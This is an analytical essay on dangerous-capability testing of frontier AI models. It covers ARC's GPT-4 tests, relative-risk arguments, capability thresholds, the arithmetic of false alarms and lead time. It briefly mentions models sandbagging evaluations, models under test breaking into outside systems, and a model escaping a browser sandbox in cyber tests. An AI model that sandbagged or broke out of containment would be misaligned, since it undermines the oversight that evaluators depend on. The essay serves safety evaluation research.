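When critics accused ARC of taking reckless risks with GPT-4 in March 2023, its defenders mostly did not claim that the tests were perfectly safe. They claimed that the tests were safer than what was about to happen anyway. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer will release the model whether or not anyone tests it.
2. The test exposes the world to less danger than the release will.
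3. The result can change what the developer does.
4. Testing therefore lowers the total risk.

The ARC member who replied to the critics argued mainly by comparing the test with the release, and thought that careful management could make the difference between them "very extreme". Other defenders pointed out that OpenAI's employees and various customers had already been using GPT-4, with less supervision, before ARC received it. They added that ARC never held the weights, so it could not have leaked them. One defender's personal guesses were that there was around an 80% chance of an AI-induced existential catastrophe, that an ARC test was far less than 1% likely to be the cause, and that ARC's testing was more than 1% likely to save the world by giving a warning in time.

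A little algebra makes clear what the premises have to deliver. Let *r* be the probability that releasing the model causes a catastrophe, and *a* the probability that the test causes one. Let *c* be the probability that, if the release would be catastrophic, the test reveals the danger and the developer holds the model back. Without the test, the risk is *r*. With it, the risk is roughly *a* + (1 − *c*)*r*. Testing lowers the total when

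*a* < *c* × *r*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe and that the test has a 1 in 10 chance of preventing it. The test is worth its risk only if its own chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. Even a test five times safer than the release would raise the total risk, because it would so rarely prevent the catastrophe.

### The comparison with a biosafety level 4 laboratory

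The critics had in mind biosafety level 4, the strictest category of laboratory containment, which scientists use for agents such as Ebola virus. One critic asked whether anyone would spray a new Ebola strain around an airport's baggage check to find out if it could start a pandemic. That critic wanted GPT-4 tested on a machine with no network connection, inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. ARC had instead used cloud servers and an unwitting TaskRabbit worker.

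A defender answered that ARC's work was the equivalent of a level 4 laboratory, given the security that GPT-4 had before and after the tests, and compared starting the tests to moving a virus from a wet market into the laboratory. This is plainly wrong as a description of ARC's containment, and the defender conceded that the security could improve, but it is much stronger as a claim about GPT-4's overall exposure. The sealed machine would also have limited the tests, because testers can't learn whether a model can hire a stranger online if it can't contact strangers. They could simulate the stranger, as ARC did for its phishing victims, but the test would be somewhat less realistic.

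The critics' best point was that ARC's safeguard might fail with later models. ARC relied on an employee to stop any dangerous message, but a person may not recognise a harmful step in a plan devised by a much more capable model. The defender replied that if GPT-4 could manipulate ARC's staff, it would already have escaped through the thousands of less cautious people who had used it. That reply works only if many people have used the model before the testers do, so it becomes weaker when testers get access earlier, as Barnes wanted. In 2026, models under test broke into outside organisations' systems, so it is also unsafe to assume that testing a model contains it better than releasing it would.

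### Three hard cases for the argument

The premise about release doesn't hold for models that researchers build only to study. Nobody plans to release a deceptive model organism, so its builders can't offset the risk of an accident against the risk of releasing it. A commenter on LessWrong distinguished between models by whether they would be likely to arise anyway. Developers may well produce ordinary misaligned models by accident, so a small risk from studying one may be worth taking. A model with the goal of making people suffer is unlikely to arise unless someone sets out to build it, so deliberately building one would add a danger that was otherwise improbable.

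Barnes accepted that her own team could become "the main people fine-tuning for nefariousness", and in that case she would have used harmless stand-ins. Researchers may be right that a model organism reduces the danger from other models, but to make that argument they have to name those models and explain how the result would help, which is harder than pointing to next month's launch.

Testing a model with its safeguards removed is harder to judge. If a company will offer a model only through its own website, with filters and refusals in place, the testers are using a more dangerous version than the public will receive. That version may need stronger containment than the company's ordinary servers provide. But users often find ways around refusals. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as a stand-in for what an attacker could get from the public version through trick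 prompts, or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. The gap between the two versions is therefore smaller than it looks, although a company can cut off a user by closing their account, which it can't do to someone running a stolen copy.

For an open-weight model, the gap nearly disappears because anyone with the skill and money can repeat the fine-tuning after release. This makes OpenAI's study one of the strongest cases for the relative-risk argument. The company created a hazard a little earlier than others could have, kept it private, and learned something about a release it could not undo.

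The argument also fails if nobody will act on the result. In the inequality, *c* is then zero, so nothing offsets any risk from the test. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum essay, objects more generally that evaluation organisations all depend on the assumption that someone will prevent the development or deployment of systems with dangerous capabilities. A weak test could also raise the risk of the release itself, if it misses a real danger and the developer releases the model more confidently as a result.

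Evaluators can reply that a government, a rival developer or the public may respond to a result even if the company does not. This reply has some merit, but it is hard to disprove because almost any result might eventually influence somebody. A developer could make the reply much more credible by stating beforehand which result would delay a release. OpenAI's unpublished thresholds may have served that purpose inside the company, but they gave outsiders no such assurance.

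### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

Virologists can compare an altered virus with the strain found in nature and say what it has gained, but a model such as GPT-4 has no natural version to compare it with. It is also unclear what counts as a gain, because a model usually acquires its abilities before it learns to refuse requests, so training the refusals away partly restores an earlier state. Testers can instead choose a practical baseline, such as the strongest model already available to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues used such baselines when they compared gpt-oss with o3 and with other open-weight models.

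Natural pathogens may also be a poor baseline for how harmful an engineered one could be, because they evolved under pressure not to destroy their hosts too quickly. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, cite a 2006 report by the US National Academies on this point. An AI baseline has the further weakness that it changes over time. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass the comparison while the total danger increases. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem themselves and recommended considering absolute risk too.

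Another difference is that almost nobody wants a more transmissible influenza virus for its own sake, while many customers will pay for a model that writes better code or understands more biology. The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* tried to separate capabilities, which people want, from gained functions, which "no sane person wants", though its author admitted that the two lie on a spectrum. A commenter answered that biology manages the same difficulty. Biologists reserve the term for a few dangerous properties and do not apply it to bacteria engineered to make insulin. The AI equivalent would be to name the dangerous skills, such as finding undiscovered software flaws, and avoid training models on them.

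That answer helps with deliberate training, but OpenAI's cybersecurity results suggest that it would miss a lot. Training on hacking puzzles barely improved the model, and a lack of general skills held it back. A developer who improved those skills for ordinary customers could make the model much better at hacking without running an experiment that anyone would call gain-of-function, so a rule that covers only research with a dangerous purpose would not apply. The July 2026 biology policy also covers unintended outcomes. AI developers would need something similar, with tests during ordinary development.

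Software is also easier to copy than most things in a laboratory. A thief can duplicate a model's weights exactly, and a published file may be impossible to recall once it spreads. Pannu and colleagues give the example of a model trained on genetic sequences. As a precaution, its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. Within a few weeks of the model's publication, other scientists had fine-tuned it on such viruses.

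A virus copies itself in any host it can infect, while a stolen model needs suitable hardware and someone to run it, unless it becomes able to arrange both, so copying does not always make AI the more dangerous case. Testers still have to contain the weights and the methods as well as the machine on which the test runs. ARC had no access to GPT-4's weights, which limited its tests but also meant that a break-in at ARC could not have released the model. OpenAI's fine-tuning produced new weights that somebody had to guard. Because methods can be copied too, publication needs care, and Wallace and colleagues described their training only at a high level. The forum post adds that code or text that researchers put online may end up in the training data of later models, a hazard with no close parallel in virology.

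### ARC's oversight committee

Researchers who judge the risk of their own experiments may underestimate it, because they may be attached to the work and because the people least worried about a risk are the most likely to take it on. Barnes's team therefore set up the outside board she had said was in preparation. METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, a page that still uses the team's old name, ARC Evals, acknowledges that the team's experiments could cause harm without proper supervision, and that publishing its methods in full could help others build dangerous capabilities.

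The page commits the team to a version of the relative-risk argument. The team may impose risks on society only when they are small compared with those that AI developers impose, and when the benefits are large enough to match. The first condition allows the team to impose more risk as the industry becomes more reckless. The second is a useful restraint because it rules out a test that is safer than a release but will achieve nothing.

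The committee was to advise on the activities with the greatest potential for catastrophic damage. It could not legally bind or represent ARC Evals. Its only sanction was public criticism, which could hurt ARC Evals because its influence depends on its reputation, but only if the members learned about an experiment and chose to speak out. The page does not say that the team must get the committee's approval before an experiment. A US biologist seeking federal money for potential gain-of-function research faces a stronger check, because the July 2026 policy makes funding depend on outside review.

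It is unclear whether the committee still exists. ARC Evals became a separate non-profit and took the name METR in December 2023, according to METR's announcement at the time. The current About METR page covers the organisation's staff, advisers, funding and conflict-of-interest policy, but does not mention the committee. METR does not appear to have announced disbanding the committee or to have published any of its advice.

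## Which test results should trigger a change

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, so a developer has to work back from the attack to something it can measure, such as a score on a set of laboratory questions, and decide what score would be concerning. OpenAI said it had done this for gpt-oss in biology but did not publish the thresholds.

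### From a feared attack to a test score

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these commitments in 2023, calls them "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international-affairs research institute. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to arrange them. He calls X a "tripwire capability", which corresponds to the capability threshold.

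His main example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the threshold when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

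Several steps connect the feared attack to the trigger, and each can fail in its own way.

| Step | In the expert-adviser example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | A catastrophic chemical or biological attack | A harm that nobody listed comes first |
| Threat scenario | Would-be attackers lack expert advice, and a model supplies it | Something else holds attackers back, such as materials or manual skill |
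| Capability threshold | The advice gives an attacker a substantial chance of success | Evaluators disagree about what "substantial" means |
| Proxy test | The model answers technical questions about biology and chemistry | The questions are much easier than the real task, or the model has memorised the answers |
| Trigger | The model does at least as well as people working without AI | Poor elicitation keeps a capable model below the trigger |

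Mistakes in the threat scenario are hard to notice because every later step can work as intended and still measure the wrong thing. Karnofsky describes an experiment that could expose such a mistake without using a model. Volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble parts of weapons production. Some can message a human expert, who stands in for a future AI model, while the others work without one. If the expert makes little difference, a model that imitates the expert probably won't help much either. If the expert does help, the transcripts show where people got stuck, and evaluators can turn those moments into test questions. For example, they might give a model a photograph of a volunteer's work and ask it what went wrong.

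Nobody can run the test that would come closest to showing whether a model helps amateurs make and release a biological weapon. Researchers would have to give determined amateurs a model and basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Researchers can approximate this test by using a pathogen that doesn't spread between people, but such studies are expensive and slow, so developers have relied mostly on benchmarks.

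### How developers word their thresholds

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, pointed out that companies had published thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He proposed that a threshold should rest on a plausible threat and call for protections that are hard to put in place, because a developer can adopt easy ones as soon as a risk seems possible. The potential damage should also be very high, with at least a nontrivial likelihood of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a similar bar, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

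OpenAI's framework is version 2, dated April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed more often and reached version 3.4 in July 2026. The table compares the wording of both with that of Google DeepMind's original framework, which Karnofsky quoted in 2024. CB-1 and CB-2 are short names for Anthropic's two chemical and biological thresholds.

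| Threshold | Operative words | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Description |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Description |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | "double the rate of progress" | Number, plus a judgment about the cause |
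| OpenAI, High in biology | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Description |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | Description |
| OpenAI, Critical in self-improvement | "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new model generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time" | Description or number |
| Google DeepMind, biology (2024) | "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats" | Description |

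Both numbers concern the speed of AI research. The biology thresholds are all descriptions, and somebody has to judge whether a model fits them.

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds show how much that judgment involves. CB-1 concerns people with roughly an undergraduate science degree who want to make or obtain a known type of weapon. A fairly direct test would give students a harmless task of similar difficulty and measure how much more often they succeed with the model than without it. The evaluators would still have to decide how large an improvement counts as "significantly" helping.

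Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a well-funded team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches the threshold if the team could use it to design and deploy a new agent without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom the team would otherwise need. The agent must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. CB-2 is much harder to test than CB-1 because the specialists are difficult to recruit for a comparison and nobody should complete the task. A model could reach CB-1 by being good at troubleshooting published protocols and still be far from CB-2, which requires original design.

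Anthropic measures the model's help under CB-2 against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while OpenAI's baseline for High in biology is the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline doesn't rise with each release, a problem Wallace and colleagues worried about when open-weight models are compared with one another. But each year it gets harder to reconstruct what a novice could have done in 2021, because volunteers in a control group may have already learned from a chatbot even if they are told not to use one.

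None of these threshold descriptions names a test or score that would trigger a change. Anthropic acknowledges that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has reached a threshold. It asks instead for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and accepts that developers may differ about what makes an argument strong. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the 2025 version was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. The critic also objected that the document commits OpenAI to little because it doesn't say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

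### Anthropic's research-speed threshold

A numerical threshold can still leave a lot to decide, as Anthropic found in 2026. Anthropic has a threshold for automated AI research because faster research could bring all the other dangers sooner. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also meet it through a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, defined as a doubling in its rate.

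Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold combined gain. At double the rate, a single year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic (2026) clarified this definition in April after readers pointed out that the original was unclear.

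In August, Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. It invited METR to examine the claim and gave it 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best estimate was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. But METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, a range that extends well below and well above the threshold. METR attributed about 80% of the increase in speed to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version of METR's findings.

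Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces what happened next through the documents for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. In an early version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it reported that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Yet in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner concludes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

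So Anthropic had to choose a baseline, estimate its own speed, judge the cause and make a forecast before it could apply the number. The number was still useful because METR could compare its estimate with a stated threshold, and readers can see that the estimate was too uncertain to settle the matter. They could not have seen this if the policy had referred only to research becoming much faster.

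### How the frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI examined how much developers had committed to. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

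Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere, a company that sells AI models to businesses, had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, which is what a company would have scored if it had matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
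| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The peer ceiling is lowest for analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state the greatest risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. The company would then set a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once that sign appears. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept. Without that figure, an outsider can't tell whether a phrase such as "significantly help" sets the threshold in the right place, because the company hasn't said what the threshold is meant to achieve. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified, the failure in the top row of the expert-adviser table.

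The percentages depend on the criteria and weights the researchers chose, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgment. They scored written commitments, so a company with good habits but a thin document would score poorly. They also accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study, so its 34% applies to an earlier version. The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss, because it includes only practices that at least one company had already adopted.

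### Ruling danger out and finding it

An easy test can show that a model isn't dangerous but can't show that it is. If a model can't answer basic questions about virology, it is unlikely to guide an amateur through making a virus. If it answers them all, the evaluators need a harder test, since plenty of people who could answer them couldn't make a weapon.

Difficult tests, by contrast, are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at ruling it out. If a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as hard as making a weapon, evaluators have good reason to think it has the ability, but if it fails, they can't be sure it doesn't, because their elicitation may have been weak. OpenAI's framework also describes "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a test than it would under real conditions. OpenAI plans to respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes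 this, or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that somebody could run within about a year, for when easy tests no longer reassure anyone. Developers could then design cheaper tests of skills that a model would need to succeed at the limit eval, so that failing a cheaper test would be evidence that the model would fail the limit eval too. A model that did well on a limit eval might still be harmless, but nobody would have a practical way to find out, so Karnofsky thought that the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

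Many models will score too high on the easy tests for a developer to rule out a dangerous ability, even though they haven't demonstrated it. If this uncertainty is a trigger, the developer must take precautions unless it has good evidence of safety, rather than waiting for good evidence of danger. The July 2026 biology policy similarly requires a scientist to halt as soon as an experiment "may meet" the definition of dangerous research.

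OpenAI acted on this kind of result in August 2026 while developing a model called Astra. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity involves zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), internal evaluations over a few days had shown such large gains that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Although OpenAI had not yet found that Astra had reached that level, it paused internal work on Astra that lacked its stricter security controls and extended monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent.

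On 1 September, 25 days after that announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All of them were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during that test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

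This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability because Astra carried out the attacks instead of answering questions about them. But it doesn't exactly match OpenAI's threshold, which requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The results OpenAI described come from browser software and one operating system. The company may have had more evidence, but at some point it had to judge that a few systems were enough to stand for many, and it erred on the side of caution.

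A trigger worded as "cannot rule out" is incomplete until the developer says how sure it has to be. Nobody can rule out danger with complete certainty, so if the trigger were taken literally, every model would set it off. A 1% limit on the chance of danger requires better tests than a 10% limit. One advantage of the rule is that it gives the developer a reason to test well, because poor tests leave more models that it can't clear.

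### Weighing false alarms against missed dangers

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much a test result can tell a developer. Suppose that before testing, a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. The test raises the alarm for 90% of dangerous models, and also for 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The test catches 45 of the dangerous ones and raises 95 false alarms. The chance that a model is dangerous, given an alarm, is therefore

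45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%.

Most alarms are false, even though the test is fairly good, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. The other 860 models pass, and five of them, or about 0.6%, are dangerous.

Now suppose that poor elicitation leads the testers to detect only half of the dangerous models. Of the 880 models that then get the all-clear, 25 are dangerous, or about 2.8%. The developer sees the same result as before, but the remaining risk is almost five times higher. With better elicitation and a lower trigger, the developer could catch 98% of dangerous models, but would also raise the alarm for 30% of safe ones.

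| Test | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Chance of danger after an alarm | Chance of danger after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 of 50 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| Weak elicitation | 25 of 50 | 95 | 21% | 2.8% |
| Lower trigger | 49 of 50 | 285 | 15% | 0.15% |

Compared with the original test, the lower trigger catches four more dangerous models and raises 190 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing one dangerous model does more harm than about 48 false alarms, each of which means a few weeks of delay and extra testing. That is almost certainly true of a model that could help someone make a weapon capable of causing a pandemic, but it may not be true of one that might make fraud somewhat easier.

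After a test result, precautions that would prevent the harm are worth taking when the chance of danger multiplied by the severity of the harm exceeds the burden of the precautions. After an alarm from the original test, the harm has to be only about three times as great as that burden. After an all-clear, it has to be 172 times as great, or about 35 times if elicitation was weak. A developer that hasn't worked hard on elicitation should therefore keep some of its precautions even when the test finds nothing.

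The chance that a model is dangerous before it is tested also matters. If that chance is 30% for the next generation of models, an all-clear from the original test leaves a risk of about 4.5%. A test that was good enough last year may therefore not be good enough now, even if it works just as well. Developers don't know any of these percentages with much confidence. The detection rate is especially uncertain, because they have few known dangerous models to check it on.

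A developer can reduce the disruption from false alarms by taking minor, reversible precautions after the initial alarm, then running a harder test before doing anything more disruptive. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August and September roughly followed this pattern. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, a second alarm raises the chance of danger from 32% to about 81%. The second test adds much less if both share a weakness, such as poor prompting, because they will tend to miss the same models. The precautions also have to stay in place while the harder test runs. The longer this whole process takes, the further below the capability threshold the initial alarm must be set.

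### Fixed numbers and judgment

A fixed number makes it harder for a developer to change its mind after seeing the result. If the test is instead whether a model "significantly" helps novices, the people deciding may want the answer to be no. Outsiders can also check a number if they can repeat the test, and they can see when a company raises it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons since the previous report. When a company changes a description, readers can't easily tell whether the new one is stricter or looser.

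OpenAI has proposed building shared thresholds partly on a number. In a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next pieces of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

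(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, the same as if it were choosing at random among ten options. Lower perplexity is better. A developer can calculate it with little computation for any standard language model, including during training.

But perplexity doesn't directly measure the risk of any particular harm. A model could become better at predicting text in general without becoming better at making weapons, or the reverse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch. Two developers that use different texts,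 or divide them into different units, will get different numbers for equally good models. Outsiders also can't verify the values that OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI expects that interpreting shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

Judgment also handles surprises better than a fixed rule does. During a test about known flaws, Astra used two unreported ones. A rule based only on the final score would have missed this, though it was one of the most worrying things Astra did. A benchmark score can also cause false alarm, for example when the model has memorised the answers, and an expert may recognise this.

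Fixed thresholds and expert judgment work better together if a developer gives them different roles. A result that crosses a threshold set in advance can trigger precautions without a debate about whether it counts. Experts can start the precautions earlier if they see something the threshold doesn't cover. Once a threshold has triggered the precautions, the developer should have to show why the alarm was false before calling them off, preferably to an outside reviewer with access to the evidence. This approach leads to more false alarms but fewer missed dangers, so it makes most sense for thresholds such as CB-2, where a single miss could be catastrophic.

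## Whether a trigger leaves enough time to act

A developer that spots a warning sign still needs time to do something about it. Lead time runs from the moment a model's ability reaches the trigger to the moment it reaches the capability threshold. Response time is how long the developer needs to notice the result, decide what it means and put safeguards in place. The trigger is early enough only if

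lead time > response time.

Response time is the sum of the interval between tests, the time to decide and the time to build safeguards. The whole interval counts because a model might reach the trigger the day after a test, and nobody would find out until the next test.

### Calculating the lead time

Lead time depends on how far the trigger is below the threshold and how fast models improve. METR tracks improvement with a measure called the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

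Suppose the time horizon of the best models doubles every *D* months. After *t* months, it has grown from the trigger level to the trigger level × 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting this equal to the threshold level and solving for *t* gives

lead time = *D* × log₂(threshold level / trigger level).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the trigger and the threshold.

A hypothetical developer has safeguards that would no longer be enough for a model that can do 16-hour tasks. It sets its trigger at 2-hour tasks, three doublings lower. It tests every six months, takes one month to decide and needs six months to build safeguards, so its response time is 13 months.

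| Doubling time | Lead time from the 2-hour trigger | Long enough? | Highest trigger that would be early enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | Yes | 4.4 hours |
| 4 months | 12 months | No | 1.7 hours |
| 89 days | About 9 months | No | About 45 minutes |

The last column uses the formula rearranged to give the trigger, which equals the threshold × 2^(−response time/*D*). Each time the developer halves the trigger, it gains one doubling time. That is seven months when growth is slow but only three when growth is fast and the developer most needs the time. A very low trigger also causes more false alarms.

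Testing more often saves the same amount of time no matter how fast models improve. With an 89-day doubling time, the developer could keep its 2-hour trigger by testing about every seven weeks. It could also build some of the safeguards before any model reaches the trigger.

The developer could also stop improving the model once the trigger goes off. It then has as long as it needs to build safeguards, and the lead time only has to cover the interval between tests and the decision. In the example that is seven months, which is short enough even for the fastest growth in the table. But a pause at one company doesn't stop its rivals, or prevent customers or thieves from finding ways to get more out of a model they already have.

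### When growth is uneven

The formula assumes that ability grows at a steady rate, that the time horizon tracks the dangerous ability, that the tests measure it correctly and that the developer has set the threshold in the right place. If the threshold is wrong and models become dangerous at 8-hour tasks, the developer has one doubling time less to act.

Growth also comes in steps, because a developer trains one model and then another. Suppose the doubling time has been 7 months, the current model is just under the 2-hour trigger, and its successor has a time horizon of nearly 8 hours. Only one doubling then remains before the 16-hour threshold, so the lead time is about 7 months instead of 21. That is just enough time to decide and build if the developer tests the new model immediately. A successor that can do 16-hour tasks would reach the trigger and the threshold at once, leaving no lead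 time.

Steady acceleration has a similar effect. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes half as long as the last, three doublings take 12.25 months instead of 21. A developer that calculated its lead time from past growth would expect to be ready eight months early but would be late.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed limitations of its misalignment assessment, including the possibility that models' abilities or tendencies change suddenly as the models grow larger.

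### How fast models are improving

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in time horizons with a larger set of tasks and found that they have doubled about every 196 days since 2019. METR had not run the oldest models on the new tasks, so it combined its earlier estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models. The doubling time was exactly the same as before, though the new trend was slightly less linear.

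METR found much faster growth when it looked only at recent models. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These estimates cover fewer models, so a few unusually strong ones could affect them more. In March, METR also corrected a modelling error, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the 89-day figure is approximate.

By early 2026, METR had measured a model with a time horizon of about five hours, so a real 2-hour trigger would already have been met. A developer setting a trigger now has to start from a higher level, which leaves fewer doublings before whatever threshold it chooses.

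The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has made similar estimates for cybersecurity tasks. It first put the doubling time at 8 months, then shortened it to 4.7. The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, that newer models had exceeded even the faster trend. With a trigger three doublings below the threshold, the revision alone would cut the lead time from 24 months to about 14. That is barely enough for a 13-month response, and too little if models keep improving faster than the trend. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in about seven months.

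Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. METR (2026) described its enlarged set of tasks as "now nearly saturated", meaning that the strongest models leave too few tasks unsolved to show how capable they are. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates with new results, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The developer in the example could therefore detect the trigger but might not be able to tell when a model had passed the threshold. METR also has limited capacity, so it may not measure a model until some time after release, and it skips some models entirely. Anyone who relies on METR's results as a trigger has to add that delay to the response time.

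Longer tasks are difficult to design. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said in a talk that METR had spent months on research tasks that would take an expert a full working day. Models already did about as well on these tasks as people did in their first two hours. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) expected that developers would find it increasingly hard to cite a model's failure on a test as evidence that it is safe. He suggested that some triggers might have to depend on other evidence, such as how much people use a model for AI research, or reports of incidents. Those signs may be more realistic than a test, but they appear after people have started using the model. A trigger based on an incident may leave no lead time for the kind of harm the incident involved.

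### How long a response takes

The developer's 13-month response time is partly realistic. Anthropic used six months as one of its testing intervals in its May 2025 policy, and aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. The six months for building safeguards is a guess, and the evidence suggests it may be too short for difficult safeguards.

Anthropic had been paying outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. It wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all of those outsiders combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company set this goal on 19 February 2026 and met it on 6 October, about seven and a half months later. The company had a technical approach in mind from the start and finished almost three months ahead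 of its target date. This was one project among many and it wasn't a response to a trigger, but a developer that began similar work only after a trigger went off would need to allow at least as much time.

Deciding can also take longer than a month. METR's inconclusive review of Anthropic's research speed took 11 weeks, nearly one doubling at the 89-day rate. A careful outside review therefore uses up a lot of lead time unless the developer takes precautions during the review.

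Small companies may have more trouble responding in time. Painter noted that some companies have reached the frontier with fewer than 30 employees. Someone at a company of about that size told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean halting its research and moving the entire team onto security. Painter also thought the most dangerous abilities might require protections that aren't technically possible yet. In that case, nobody can say how long the response will take, so the developer can't rely on any trigger unless it is also willing to stop.

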